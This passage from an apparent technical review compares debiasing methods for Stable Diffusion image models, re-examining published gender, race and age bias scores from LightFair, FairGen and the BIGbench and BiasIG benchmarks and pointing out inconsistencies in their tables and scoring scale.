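Here ρ is a constant. If all the distances are equal, so are the probabilities. But the formula leaves out the U-Net, and the same paper shows that the U-Net amplifies any bias it receives from the text encoder. Equal distances are therefore a useful rule of thumb, but they don't guarantee unbiased images.

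The results are also not perfectly balanced. LightFair reports pairwise disparity across two gender groups and three racial groups, so the maximum for race is .67.

| Model | Gender: before and after | Race: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | .73, .30 | .54, .18 |
| SD 2.1 | .85, .33 | .63, .40 |

In a separate test of the method's components on SD 1.5, the three losses together reduced gender disparity from .70 to .45. Restricting the comparison to the person in each picture lowered it further to .34.

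The improvement was smaller for free-form captions such as "A taxi driver from Crimea", where the gender disparity fell from .61 to .48. These captions use the same six occupations as the main test (doctor, CEO, taxi driver, nurse, artist and teacher). LightFair's training takes a named occupation as input, so these tests don't show how well the method works for occupations it hasn't trained on. Shen and colleagues tested occupations that they had kept out of training, so their result is more informative for anyone who can't predict what users will type.

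LightFair can also work alongside other methods. Adding it to fairness finetuning reduced the gender disparity from .38 to .23, and adding it to UCE reduced it from .78 to .31. It made little difference in a version of Stable Diffusion that replaces the U-Net with a transformer, as many newer image models do. The disparity there started at only .33 and fell to .29.

### FairGen: steering with a memory

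Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *FairGen*, keep the basic idea of Fair Diffusion but change how the program chooses the edit texts and the direction. Instead of using one fixed pair of texts, FairGen has a language model write a pair to fit each prompt. For "A computer programmer works hard in office", one text might be "A female computer programmer works hard in office" and the other its male counterpart. The difference between the two predictions then isolates what the person's sex changes in that particular scene:

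ε̄ = γ · ε(zₜ, c) + (1 − γ) · I · [ε(zₜ, c_f) − ε(zₜ, c_m)]

Here c_f and c_m are the encoded female and male versions of the prompt, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the prompt and the edit. I is 1 for a push towards women and −1 for a push towards men.

A memory determines I. It groups similar prompts and records the mix of people in the images already generated for each group. If the images for programmers have mostly shown men, the next one is steered towards women. As with DebiasPI, this corrects for chance imbalances, which independent coin flips can't do. It also provides the running count across users that a public image service would need, but this requires storing a representation of what people type. Kang and colleagues recognise the privacy problem and suggest adding noise to the stored data.

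FairGen applies the edit only in the middle quarter of the generation steps. In FairGen's own test on SD 2, the gender score (lower is better) was .231 for edits in the middle quarter, .496 for the first quarter and .276 for the last. Editing in the last quarter also made the images match their prompts less well. LightFair waits until a quarter of the process is over before editing, which is consistent with the weak effect of early edits.

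The team wrote a benchmark of 2,000 prompts about fields such as healthcare, finance and sport. Most describe a scene, such as a labourer laying bricks for a new building. The team tested on half of the prompts, with equal shares as the target, and generated ten images for each.

| Model | Gender: before and after | Race: before and after | Age: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2 | .734, .231 | .500, .217 | .894, .683 |
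| SDXL | .730, .267 | .718, .257 | .829, .604 |

These scores can't match the paper's definition, which is the absolute difference between a group's actual share and its target share. With a 50% target, that difference can't exceed .5. Plain SD 2 also scored .982 when the target was no men and .482 when it was only men, but under this definition the two scores would add up to 1. The scores may still rank the methods correctly, but they can't be converted into shares of men and women.

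FairGen also had an advantage in this test, because Kang and colleagues trained its language model on 40% of the benchmark's prompts, then refined it on another 10% using the bias score itself. VersusDebias benefited from a similar overlap between its tuning and its test. The labels came from a vision-language model that agreed with human annotators on 87% of images for gender, 78% for race and 83% for age.

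FairGen did even better on an older set of simple occupation prompts, where it reduced the gender score on SD 2 from .798 to .160. The paper lists FairGen's training time as zero, which is true of the image model but leaves out the language model. Generating the images for the main benchmark took 14.9 hours with FairGen and 12.3 hours without it.

Independent of any prompt, a program can also work out a correction for a whole batch of images at once. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, add a small push u to the generation process at each moment t:

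dx/dt = f(x, t) + g(x, t) · u(t)

The function f is the model's normal update and g determines how the push acts on the image x. The program searches for the pushes that minimise

D(batch mix ‖ target mix) + (ρ/2) · ∫ ‖u(t)‖² dt

D measures how far the mix of people in the batch is from the target, and the second term penalises large pushes, which could spoil the pictures. Like the alignment loss in fairness finetuning, D applies to the whole batch, not to single images. The weights stay the same, so a new target needs no retraining. The method is for diffusion models that take no text prompt, so its results provide little evidence about Stable Diffusion. Luan and colleagues point out that most earlier fairness methods work only in models with text prompts.

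### Reruns of Fair Diffusion and fairness finetuning

Three of these papers used Fair Diffusion and fairness finetuning as baselines, which gives some outside evidence on both. The table shows the gender scores, where lower is better. The scores for Kim and colleagues are pairwise disparities calculated from the shares they published. The scores from Kang and colleagues are on the paper's own uncertain scale and can be compared only within a row.

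| Test | No debiasing | Fair Diffusion | Fairness finetuning | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, SD 1.5, 8 professions | .81 | .33 | .53 | .34 |
| Kim and colleagues, SD 1.5, 35 professions | .65 | .27 | .48 | .43 |
| Kim and colleagues, SD 2, 8 professions | .89 | .27 | not tested | .68 |
| *LightFair*, SD 1.5 | .73 | .79 | .38 | .30 |
| Kang and colleagues, SD 2, simple prompts | .80 | .52 | .39 | .16 |
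| Kang and colleagues, SD 2, scenes | .73 | .71 | .34 | .23 |
| Kang and colleagues, SDXL, scenes | .73 | .45 | .30 | .27 |

Fairness finetuning reduced the gender skew by 26% to 59% in these tests, less than in the original test, where the disparity fell by about two thirds. The smallest reductions come from Kim and colleagues, who used the released weights with prompts that differ from the training template, including phrases such as "digital art" and "in the workplace". This fits the weaker results that Shen and colleagues found for free-form captions. Kang and colleagues must have trained new versions for SD 2 and SDXL, since the released weights are for SD 1.5. Images from these versions also matched the prompts less well than those from the unmodified models, which wasn't the case in the original experiments.

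Fair Diffusion's results vary far more, from a 70% reduction to a slight increase. Kim and colleagues confirm that they drew the direction at random for each image, as the method requires, and found a large improvement on both models. This makes it more likely that the failure in *LightFair* came from the set-up, such as a fixed direction, rather than the method.

Even the favourable reruns don't fully reproduce the original result, in which the medians for male-leaning and female-leaning occupations both fell between 46% and 54% women. Of the eight professions tested on SD 1.5, only doctors fell within that range. CEOs and technicians missed it by about a percentage point, which is within sampling error, but men made up only 16% to 33% of the images in the four female-dominated professions. Pilots went from 15% women to 74%. If half the pilot images were pushed towards each gender, at least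 48% of those pushed towards men must have shown women, so steering towards "male person" seems to be the unreliable half of the method.

Kang and colleagues attribute Fair Diffusion's poor result on SD 2 to the complexity of their prompts, because the method reduced the score by 34% on simple prompts but by only 3% on scenes. On SDXL, however, it reduced the score by 38% on the same scenes. Complexity alone can't explain the difference between the models, and the settings may have suited one better than the other.

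Each team also had more reason to tune its own method than the baselines. LightFair and FairGen beat both baselines on gender and race in every comparison in their own papers. Kim and colleagues' results deserve more weight on this point because they favor Fair Diffusion over the team's own method, weak guidance. Fair Diffusion did marginally better in their main test, and much better both on SD 2 and across the 35 professions. The averages for the 35 professions may understate the bias that remains with every method, though, because opposite skews in different styles of picture can cancel out.

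For race, the reruns came closer to fairness finetuning's original result than they did for gender. The method reduced racial disparity by about 70% in the original test and 63% in the *LightFair* test, while Kang and colleagues measured reductions of 49% on SD 2 and 60% on SDXL. Fair Diffusion has no original result for race. It barely changed the racial skew in the *LightFair* test, but Kang and colleagues measured a fall from .50 to .36 on SD 2 and from .72 to .33 on SDXL.

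## The three methods on one benchmark: overall scores

Luo and colleagues tested all three methods on the same prompts, with SD 1.5 as the base model. The reruns of Fair Diffusion and fairness finetuning each used their own prompts and don't show how either method compares with PreciseDebias. In the shared test, PreciseDebias got the best overall score, fairness finetuning was close behind, and Fair Diffusion improved on plain SD 1.5 by much less. The scoring formula turns large differences into gaps of a few points, so the size of these gains is easy to misjudge. It's also doubtful that they ran Fair Diffusion in its original form.

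### One experiment in two papers

The results appear in both BIGbench and its successor, BiasIG. Luo and colleagues posted six versions of the BIGbench paper between July 2024 and March 2025. An early version covered Safe Latent Diffusion, a method for suppressing offensive images, instead of fairness finetuning. BiasIG, from April 2026, gives the same overall scores as the last version of BIGbench to two decimal places, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Besides SD 1.5, the benchmark covers seven image models without debiasing, all from 2023 or 2024.

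### Prompts, images and labels

The benchmark's 47,040 prompts cover 179 occupations, 12 pairs of opposite traits such as "rich" and "poor", and 11 kinds of relationship such as teacher and student. Implicit prompts don't specify the person's sex, race or age, while explicit prompts specify at least one. The three methods target only implicit bias, so the team scored them only on implicit prompts.

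Each prompt combines a description of a person with a scene and a string of photographic terms. For example, one prompt that Luo and colleagues released starts with "a photo of a rich black person", places that person in a luxurious living room and ends with terms such as "4k" and "vivid colors". GPT-4o wrote the scenes, and the team checked them by hand. The released explicit prompts have about 20 scenes for each description.

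This variety brings the prompts closer to what people type than "a photo of the face of a firefighter". But the scenes can themselves be skewed. Those for an attractive Black person include a designer handbag, beauty products and "practicing a makeup technique". If the implicit prompts for "an attractive person" use similar scenes, some of the bias the benchmark measures in SD 1.5 comes from hints GPT-4o put in the prompts.

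The image model generates eight images per prompt. InternVL, a vision-language model the team finetuned on FairFace, then labels the main person's sex, race and age. The program pools each description's labels across all scenes before calculating shares. The published percentages for "an attractive person" are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests 320 images for that description. Shen and colleagues used 60 images per prompt in their gender test.

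Averaged over sex, race and age, InternVL's labels matched the consensus of ten human raters 97.9% of the time. The raters decided each label by majority vote, and if the top two answers were fewer than three votes apart, they discussed the image online and voted again. Because the test used this consensus as the correct answer, it can't support BiasIG's claim that InternVL is more accurate than human consensus in ambiguous cases.

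Running the benchmark takes little compute. With eight consumer graphics cards, Luo and colleagues needed 3.4 hours to generate SD 1.5's images and 2.3 hours to label them.

### The overall scores

The implicit bias score runs up to 100, and higher means less bias.

| Version | Implicit bias score | Gain over SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 86.64 | |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.18 | 2.54 |
| PreciseDebias | 93.44 | 6.80 |
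| Fairness finetuning | 92.29 | 5.65 |

To check how much of this could be chance, the team ran the benchmark on plain SD 1.5 ten more times, twice each with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per prompt. The two runs with eight images scored 86.51 and 86.57, and all ten scores fell between 85.96 and 86.71. Even Fair Diffusion's gain is more than three times that range, so random variation in the starting noise can't explain it.

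The order of the top two is less certain. PreciseDebias leads fairness finetuning by 1.15 points, which is also more than the range between runs. But the team didn't repeat the runs for the debiasing methods, so that range doesn't include any variation from retraining the rewriter or the finetuned model. The published scores also vary in ways the repeated runs don't explain. SDXL Turbo scored 87.81 in the main test but 87.16 and 87.21 in the two repeats with eight images.

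PreciseDebias did worse in an earlier comparison by largely the same team, which tested it against VersusDebias on BIGbench prompts. It scored 80.1, and SD 1.5 scored 72.0. That test used plain cosine similarity, which the benchmark rescales. The same rescaling raises SD 1.5 to 86.0, close to its score here, but raises PreciseDebias to only 90.1, which would rank it behind fairness finetuning. The two tests may have used different settings or weights, and neither paper explains the difference.

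The overall scores for SD 1.5 and all three methods also don't match their category scores. Each overall score lies outside the range of the scores that BIGbench lists for occupations, traits and relationships, so it can't be a weighted average of them. The overall scores for the other seven models do fall within their ranges. Perhaps the overall and category scores for SD 1.5 and the three methods come from different runs. The ranking is provisional until the BIGbench team explains the mismatch.

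For comparison, the other models score between 82.35 (PixArt-Σ) and 89.32 (SDXL) without debiasing. Switching from SD 1.5 to SDXL would raise the score slightly more than adding Fair Diffusion to SD 1.5 does. The three faster versions of SDXL score 1.5 to 3.6 points below the original, so speeding up a model can lower the score by about as much as Fair Diffusion raises it. PreciseDebias and fairness finetuning raise SD 1.5's score above that of every undebiased model in the test.

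### A compressed scale

For one prompt and one attribute, the implicit bias score is

S = ½ · [(p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) + 1]

In this formula, p lists each group's share of the images, such as (0.8, 0.2) for 80% men and 20% women, and q lists the target shares. The length of p, written ‖p‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the shares match the target. The program takes a weighted average over attributes and prompts, and the papers multiply the result by 100.

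The formula maps cosine similarity's range of −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1. But shares are never negative, so their cosine similarity can't fall below 0 and the score can't fall below 50. A score of 50 requires a total mismatch, such as only men for a job with a target of only women.

When the target is 50/50, the formula reduces to

S = ½ · [1 + 1 / √(1 + d²)]

where d is the pairwise disparity, the difference between the two shares. The table shows the resulting scores.

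| Split | Pairwise disparity | Implicit bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 100 |
| 60/40 | .20 | 99.0 |
| 70/30 | .40 | 96.4 |
| 80/20 | .60 | 92.9 |
| 90/10 | .80 | 89.0 |
| 100/0 | 1 | 85.4 |

A model that draws only men gets 85.4, so the range from perfect balance to total exclusion covers fewer than 15 points. Scores change least near balance, where going from 60/40 to 50/50 adds only one point. The lowest possible score drops when there are more groups. For example, a model that draws only white people gets 75 when the target is equal shares for four races.

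On this scale, a large drop in disparity raises the score only slightly. In Shen and colleagues' main gender result, finetuning cut the average disparity from .67 to .23, or from an average split of about 84/16 to about 62/38. For a single prompt with those disparities, the score would rise from about 91.5 to 98.7, an improvement of less than 8%, although the disparity fell by two thirds.

The compression's one advantage is that sampling error hardly affects the score. In a test with 60 images per prompt, chance alone gives a balanced model a gender disparity of about .10. With 320 images, chance would lower a balanced model's implicit bias score for sex by less than 0.1 points.

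The target matters more, because the benchmark's targets for sex and age in occupations come from US labour statistics, and a method that aims for equal shares loses points wherever the workforce is unequal. In the US figures that Gupta and Brown use, women make up 4% of construction workers. Against that target, a model that draws only men scores 99.96, while one that draws half women scores 86.8. The version of fairness finetuning that Shen and colleagues released aims for equal shares, so its score of 92.29 could understate how evenly it draws men and women.

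### "Limited efficacy" and a "substantial" gain

Luo and colleagues describe the results in very different ways. In the overview of BiasIG, they attribute "limited efficacy" to the debiasing methods, but they later call PreciseDebias's 7.8% improvement "substantial". The contrast is sharper in BIGbench, where they describe debiasing methods as "not effective" in one passage and PreciseDebias as significantly better than the general models in another.

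The 7.8% is the 6.80-point gain divided by SD 1.5's score of 86.64. This percentage means little because 50 of those 86.64 points are guaranteed. Without them, the same gain would be a 19% improvement.

A better measure is how much of the 13.36-point gap between SD 1.5's score and a perfect 100 each method closes. Fair Diffusion closes 19%, PreciseDebias 51% and fairness finetuning 42%. These percentages don't depend on where the scale starts, but they make the gains look larger than measuring pairwise disparity would. Near balance, the gap grows with the square of the disparity, so cutting the disparity by about 30% closes half the gap.

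The last column below converts each result into the cut in disparity that would close the same share of the gap for a single prompt with a 50/50 target. The column gives a range because the figure depends on how skewed the prompt was at the start. The conversion is rough because the real scores also include race, age and unequal targets.

| Method | Gain as a percentage of SD 1.5's score | Share of the gap closed | Equivalent cut in disparity |
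|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | 2.9% | 19% | 10–15% |
| PreciseDebias | 7.8% | 51% | 30–40% |
| Fairness finetuning | 6.5% | 42% | 24–33% |

"Limited" is a fair description of Fair Diffusion's result, but it understates the effect of PreciseDebias and fairness finetuning, which remove a noticeable part of the skew but leave most of the disparity in place. In Shen and colleagues' own tests, fairness finetuning cut the disparity by about two thirds for gender and 70% for race. Much of the gap between those results and the benchmark scores probably comes from what the benchmark measures. It scores age, which PreciseDebias doesn't adjust and which fairness finetuning corrects only in a separate version of the model. It also compares race with global population figures, while fairness finetuning aims for equal shares.

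### The manifestation factor

The benchmark also includes a manifestation factor, η, which distinguishes between two kinds of bias that Luo and colleagues call ignorance and discrimination. A model that draws white people for both "rich" and "poor" shows ignorance, because it favours the same group whatever the prompt. If it draws white people as rich and Black people as poor, it shows discrimination.

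The program compares the images for a favourable prompt and its unfavourable opposite, and calculates for each group

α = k · [(p − p′)² + (q − q′)²]

Here p is the group's share in the images for the favourable prompt and p′ is its target share. The values q and q′ are the corresponding shares for the unfavourable prompt, and k is a weight. The factor starts at 0.5. The program subtracts α if the group is over-represented for both prompts or under-represented for both, and adds α if it is over-represented for one and under-represented for the other. The papers multiply the result by 100, so a value above 50 means discrimination outweighs ignorance.

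For example, suppose the target is 50% women, the weight is 1, and women make up 30% of the rich people and 65% of the poor people in the images. The deviations are −20 and +15 percentage points, so α is 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625. Men deviate by the same amounts in the opposite directions and add another 0.0625, which brings η to 62.5. If women instead made up 35% of the poor people, the deviations would be just as large, but women would be under-represented in both groups and η would be 37.5.

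SD 1.5 scored 64.03, and all three debiasing methods brought the score closer to 50. It fell to 58.34 with Fair Diffusion, 57.59 with PreciseDebias and 55.92 with fairness finetuning. Repeated runs of SD 1.5 scored between 63.95 and 64.15, so chance can't account for the drops.

BIGbench contradicts itself about what the drop means. In the main text, it presents the lower values as an improvement, which fits the methods' aim of balancing the groups. But in the caption of the table with the same numbers, it states that debiasing methods "can exacerbate discrimination tendencies", which would require higher values. It also describes lower implicit bias scores as better there, contrary to the paper's definition. The printed formula for η has its signs reversed, so favouring the same group for both prompts would raise η.

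BiasIG corrects the signs and the direction of the bias scores in its caption but leaves the values of η unchanged, so the errors were probably in the write-up, not the calculation. If so, all three methods reduced the measured tendency towards discrimination, but none eliminated it, since all the values are still above 50.

But the drop doesn't show that the methods changed the kind of bias. Because α depends on the size of the deviations, η moves towards 50 whenever the images get closer to their targets, even if the pattern of stereotypes stays the same. If a method shrank each of SD 1.5's deviations by 26.5%, α would fall by about 46% and η would drop from 64.0 to about 57.6, the same as PreciseDebias's value.

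The factor can also jump after a tiny change. In the example, suppose women still make up 30% of the rich people but 49% of the poor people. They are under-represented in both groups, and η is 42. If their share of the poor people rises to 51%, they are slightly over-represented there and η is 58, which changes the diagnosis from ignorance to discrimination. Averaging over many pairs should smooth out some of these jumps, but a single pair is weak evidence of the kind of bias.

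The released prompts also pair the adjectives with different scenes. Attractive people handle fashion accessories and beauty products, while unattractive people sit with notebooks or review papers. If the implicit pairs differ in the same way, a model could draw more women for "attractive" because of the beauty products, and the program would still count the difference as an effect of the adjective.

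BIGbench interprets the high values of η as evidence that the bias comes from careless data collection rather than a shortage of data. BiasIG makes the milder claim that the training data contains stereotypes as well as imbalances. η is consistent with both explanations, but it can't show where a bias comes from because it is calculated only from the demographic proportions in the generated images.

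### What the testers ran as Fair Diffusion

Luo and colleagues classify both Fair Diffusion and PreciseDebias as "prompt-based". According to the appendix to BIGbench, Fair Diffusion looks for a listed word such as "firefighter" and then adds a sex or race to the prompt in preset proportions. As described there, Fair Diffusion is a simpler version of PreciseDebias that uses a fixed list instead of a language model.

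The original Fair Diffusion leaves the prompt unchanged. In the example code that Friedrich and colleagues published, the edit texts go into a separate setting that steers the noise prediction.

The appendix also lists as a limitation that Fair Diffusion can add only one protected attribute at a time, although the original can apply several edits to the same image.

The published settings are consistent with the testers having used added words, but don't prove that they did. For Fair Diffusion, BIGbench lists the same image size, sampling method, 20 generation steps and guidance scale of 7 as for SD 1.5 and PreciseDebias. It doesn't list an edit strength, threshold or warm-up period, which the original method needs, but the table may leave out settings that apply to only one method. The table also includes "VD", presumably VersusDebias, which isn't in the results, and omits fairness finetuning,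 even though the results include it.

The description of PreciseDebias is also incomplete. The appendix presents US population shares as the default target, but doesn't specify whether the tested version was trained towards those or the global racial figures that the benchmark uses for scoring. Clemmer and colleagues designed the method to follow whatever distribution the user specifies, so either choice would be legitimate, but a version trained towards the global figures would have an advantage over fairness finetuning on race.

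If the testers did add words to the prompts, Fair Diffusion's score of 89.18 measures how well a word list works. The 4.26-point gap between Fair Diffusion and PreciseDebias would then mostly reflect how much more a language model can recognise and how many attributes it can adjust at once, and couldn't be used to judge whether steering works better than rewriting.

If the testers ran the original code instead, the published example's 10 warm-up steps would have taken up half of the benchmark's 20, which could have weakened the steering. The code would also have changed images only for prompts covered by its lookup table. BIGbench reports that Fair Diffusion does badly on prompts outside the table, but not how many of the benchmark's occupations, traits and relationships the table included. Each missing entry would leave SD 1.5's images unchanged and pull the average back towards 86.64.

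## Gains by attribute and type of prompt

The overall scores combine sex, race and age, so they don't show which kind of skew each method reduced. Luo and colleagues list the implicit bias scores for each attribute in an appendix to BIGbench. By these scores, PreciseDebias and fairness finetuning improve most on race, and no method improves much on age. The same appendix splits the scores by type of prompt, but those tables show almost no improvement on race, so the two sets of tables can't both be right.

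### Sex, race and age

| Version | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 96.85 | 85.24 | 79.02 |
| Fair Diffusion | 98.13 | 86.04 | 80.57 |
| PreciseDebias | 94.92 | 96.58 | 78.65 |
| Fairness finetuning | 98.74 | 92.93 | 82.86 |

PreciseDebias gained 11.34 points on race, rising from 85.24 to 96.58, but scored lower on the other two attributes. If the target were equal quarters and one group dominated the images while the other three shared the rest evenly, this gain would mean that the dominant group shrank from 69% of the images to 42%.

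PreciseDebias had some advantage on race in BIGbench. In an earlier version of the paper, which already lists PreciseDebias's overall score of 93.44, Luo and colleagues explain that they replaced the method's US population shares with global ones because the benchmark scores race against global figures. PreciseDebias therefore aimed for the same racial mix it was graded against, while the released version of fairness finetuning aims for equal shares.

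### Why age barely moves

The caption to BIGbench's sample images reads, "All of the methods overlooked age." PreciseDebias adds words for ethnicity and gender but never for age, so its change of −0.37 points is roughly as expected. Fair Diffusion can steer age only if the user supplies edit texts for it, and according to the benchmark's description, the method handles one attribute at a time. The main version of fairness finetuning has no age term in its alignment loss, so training does not steer ages towards a target.

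In Shen and colleagues' own test, finetuning for gender and race still reduced the share of older people as a side effect. SD 1.5 already draws mostly young people, so this reduction makes the method's 3.84-point rise on age in the table surprising.

The age score has plenty of room for improvement. The benchmark counts people up to 30 as young, those from 31 to 60 as middle-aged and anyone older as elderly. If an occupation's workers were 25% young, 65% middle-aged and 10% elderly, a model that drew 80% young and 20% middle-aged people would score 78, about the same as SD 1.5's average for occupations. Raising the middle-aged share to 50% would bring the score to 95, even with no elderly people.

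Using a newer base model improves the age score more than any of the three methods does. On occupation prompts, the other seven image models in the benchmark score between 81.0 and 88.5 for age without debiasing, while the best debiased version of SD 1.5 reaches 80.1. On race, SDXL ties with SD 1.5 and the other six newer models score lower.

Most of BIGbench's totals fit a formula that gives sex and race each twice the weight of age. A method that scored perfectly on sex and race but left SD 1.5's age score unchanged would therefore total 95.8.

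### Occupations, traits and relationships

The second breakdown covers the benchmark's three types of prompt.

| Prompts | Attribute | SD 1.5 | Fair Diffusion | PreciseDebias | Fairness finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Sex | 97.17 | 96.60 | 92.46 | 98.92 |
| Occupations | Race | 84.71 | 83.90 | 83.79 | 86.34 |
| Occupations | Age | 77.97 | 80.07 | 76.07 | 78.95 |
| Occupations | Total | 88.35 | 88.21 | 85.72 | 90.40 |
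| Traits | Sex | 94.78 | 93.33 | 98.95 | 97.84 |
| Traits | Race | 85.83 | 84.33 | 83.71 | 87.46 |
| Traits | Age | 85.67 | 87.09 | 85.35 | 83.12 |
| Traits | Total | 89.37 | 88.48 | 90.13 | 90.55 |
| Relationships | Sex | 97.29 | 96.88 | 95.66 | 98.76 |
| Relationships | Race | 86.93 | 84.62 | 85.22 | 82.15 |
| Relationships | Age | 77.57 | 74.67 | 77.55 | 72.32 |
| Relationships | Total | 89.20 | 87.53 | 87.86 | 85.30 |

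Across the three types of prompt, the three debiased models score lower than SD 1.5 in six of nine totals. Fair Diffusion scores lower on all three types, although its published overall score is 2.54 points higher than SD 1.5's. PreciseDebias scores higher than SD 1.5 only on traits, and the finetuned model scores higher on occupations and traits.

The total for finetuning on traits could be 90.55 or 85.30. The second figure comes from another table in the same appendix and is identical to the total for relationships, which suggests a copying error. The attribute scores support 90.55, but that other table also lists 86.53 for favourable traits and 84.58 for unfavourable ones, which can't average to 90.55. Finetuning therefore either beat SD 1.5 on traits by 1.2 points or trailed it by 4.1.

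Finetuning did worst on relationships, losing about five points each on race and age. Those prompts describe two people in one picture, labeled "at left" and "at right". The alignment loss is computed only on the largest face, so training never corrects the second person directly. This could explain a smaller gain but hardly a decline, and Shen and colleagues measured a large drop in racial disparity for pictures of two people. The sex scores for relationships include at least one prompt with little to debias, since "husband" and "wife" already specify each person's sex.

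Luo and colleagues divide the occupations further, into 15 categories. Finetuning scored higher than SD 1.5 in 12 of them and gained most in healthcare (from 86.45 to 90.34). PreciseDebias scored lower than SD 1.5 in 13 and higher only in sports and the arts. Its scores fell most in production jobs such as butcher and machinist (89.03 to 83.09), in a mixed group that includes hairdressers and social workers (89.57 to 84.16), and in construction and similar trades (88.77 to 83.63).

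### How labour statistics penalise an even split

Those losses follow a pattern because PreciseDebias writes "male" and "female" about equally often for every job, while the benchmark scores each occupation's sex mix against US labour statistics. The table shows how a model would score if it drew both sexes equally often, and if it drew only the majority sex. The 87% for nurses is an assumed round figure, and the other shares are the US statistics that Gupta and Brown use.

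| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Score for an even split | Score for only the majority sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4% | 86.8 | 100.0 |
| Social worker | 82% | 92.1 | 98.8 |
| Nurse | 87% | 90.2 | 99.5 |
| Scientist | 48% | 100.0 | 86.7 |

A model that draws only one sex scores higher than one that draws both equally when that sex holds more than 1/√2, or about 71%, of the jobs, and lower when it holds less. On building sites, for example, a model that draws only men would score higher than one that a team had adjusted to draw equal numbers of women and men.

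Trait prompts can test this explanation. No labour statistics exist for "a generous person", so the benchmark uses global population figures, which are close to an even split between men and women. On these prompts, PreciseDebias raised the sex score from 94.78 to 98.95. For a single prompt with an even target, that is equivalent to a fall in pairwise disparity from .50 to .21. On occupations, it lowered the score from 97.17 to 92.46. Since PreciseDebias improved the balance of men and women on traits, the target probably accounts for most of the loss on occupations.

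Fairness finetuning also targets equal shares, yet its sex score on occupations rose to 98.92. A model that drew half men and half women would score much lower on jobs such as nursing and construction, so the finetuned model must have stayed well short of an even split in many such jobs.

Partial correction could produce such a score. In Kim and colleagues' rerun, SD 1.5 drew 99% of nurses as women and the finetuned model drew 79%. Against a target of 87%, SD 1.5 scores 99.5 and the finetuned model 99.7, while an even split would score 90.2. Finetuning seems to have less effect on prompts that differ from its training template, which may have raised its score here.

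Fair Diffusion's sex score fell by 1.45 points on trait prompts, where the target is close to an even split, so labour statistics don't explain its scores. A lookup table without trait words doesn't explain the fall either, because it would have left those images, and therefore the score, unchanged.

### The contradiction over race

PreciseDebias scores 96.58 for race overall, but 83.79 on occupations, 83.71 on traits and 85.22 on relationships. The overall score can't be an average of the other three, however they are weighted, because it is higher than all of them. Finetuning has the same problem for race, with 92.93 overall and at most 87.46 on any type of prompt, and Fair Diffusion has it for both race and sex.

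If occupations count for about 69% of the average, traits for 14.5% and relationships for 16.5%, SD 1.5's scores by prompt type reproduce its published scores for sex, race and age to within 0.01. The table applies those weights to the three methods and compares the results with the published figures.

| Score | SD 1.5 | Fair Diffusion | PreciseDebias | Fairness finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
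| Sex, published | 96.85 | 98.13 | 94.92 | 98.74 |
| Sex, recalculated | 96.84 | 96.17 | 93.93 | 98.74 |
| Race, published | 85.24 | 86.04 | 96.58 | 92.93 |
| Race, recalculated | 85.24 | 84.08 | 84.02 | 85.81 |
| Age, published | 79.02 | 80.57 | 78.65 | 82.86 |
| Age, recalculated | 79.02 | 80.19 | 77.66 | 78.46 |
| Overall, published | 86.64 | 89.18 | 93.44 | 92.29 |
| Overall, recalculated | 88.64 | 88.14 | 86.71 | 89.58 |

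In the recalculated figures, only finetuning improves on plain SD 1.5, by less than a point, and PreciseDebias comes last. In the earlier illustration with equal quarters, a racial score of 84.02 would mean the dominant group appears in 72% of the images instead of 42%.

The published baseline score for SD 1.5, 86.64, may also be wrong. The same weights give 88.64, exactly two points higher, which suggests a misprint. They reproduce the published overall scores of SDXL and Stable Cascade to two decimal places and come within 0.9 points for the other five newer models. However, all ten repeat runs of SD 1.5 scored between 85.96 and 86.71, a range that includes the published score. If 88.64 is correct, Fair Diffusion's published gain shrinks from 2.54 points to 0.54, PreciseDebias's from 6.80 to 4.80 and finetuning's from 5.65 to 3.65.

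BiasIG doesn't resolve any of this, because it repeats the overall scores without a correction and leaves out the attribute tables for the three methods. The dataset that Luo and colleagues released with the paper contains the prompts and target statistics but no generated images or labels, so outsiders can check the targets but can't recalculate the scores.

Other evidence supports the higher racial scores. When largely the same team compared PreciseDebias with VersusDebias, also using global targets, PreciseDebias scored 95.6 for race, equivalent to 97.8 on the benchmark's scale. In the reruns reported in *LightFair* and by Kang and colleagues, finetuning reduced racial disparity by about half to two thirds. A rise from 85.24 to only 85.81 would be hard to reconcile with that, but a rise to 92.93 is plausible. The racial gains are therefore probably real, and the errors are more likely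 to be in the tables by prompt type. However, the VersusDebias comparison isn't independent, and nobody outside the team has tested PreciseDebias on this benchmark.

Finetuning's gain on sex is the most reliable result, because it appears on every type of prompt and the recalculated score matches the published one exactly. The lack of progress on age is also reliable, since no version of the figures shows an overall gain of more than four points. PreciseDebias's fall on sex in occupations is believable too, because the labour statistics explain it well.

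It is unclear whether PreciseDebias or finetuning ranks first. Even if the published attribute scores are correct, finetuning scores 93.24 and PreciseDebias 92.33 when sex and race are counted twice and age once. PreciseDebias leads only if race makes up more than half of the total. In BiasIG, Luo and colleagues take its lead over finetuning as a sign of the potential of rewriting prompts with language models, but these numbers don't support that conclusion. It is equally unclear whether Fair Diffusion improved on SD 1.5 at all.

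### When correcting race changes sex

Separate scores for sex, race and age can also hide what a method does to combinations of them. The share of women in a set of images depends on its racial mix:

P(woman) = Σ P(race) · P(woman | race), summed over all races

A method that changes only the racial mix of the images can shift the overall share of women, even if the share of women within each race stays the same. In Luo and colleagues' "tennis player" test on SDXL Turbo, women made up 51% of the players by default, but between 22% (South Asian) and 56% (White) when the prompt named a race. A prompt rewriter that gave each race a quarter of the images would balance race as designed, but it would lower the overall share of women to 38% and raise the pairwise gender disparity from .02 to .23.

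This would barely show in the benchmark. With an even split as the target, the sex score would fall from about 100 to 98.7, while the racial score could rise by ten points or more.

If each share comes from 320 images, as most of the published percentages suggest, the five-point rise for White players could be due to chance, but the falls for the other three groups are too large for that. Luo and colleagues suspect that the training data contains few South Asian women who play tennis, but didn't check. The example also covers only one prompt on one model, and the women's share might rise for another sport.

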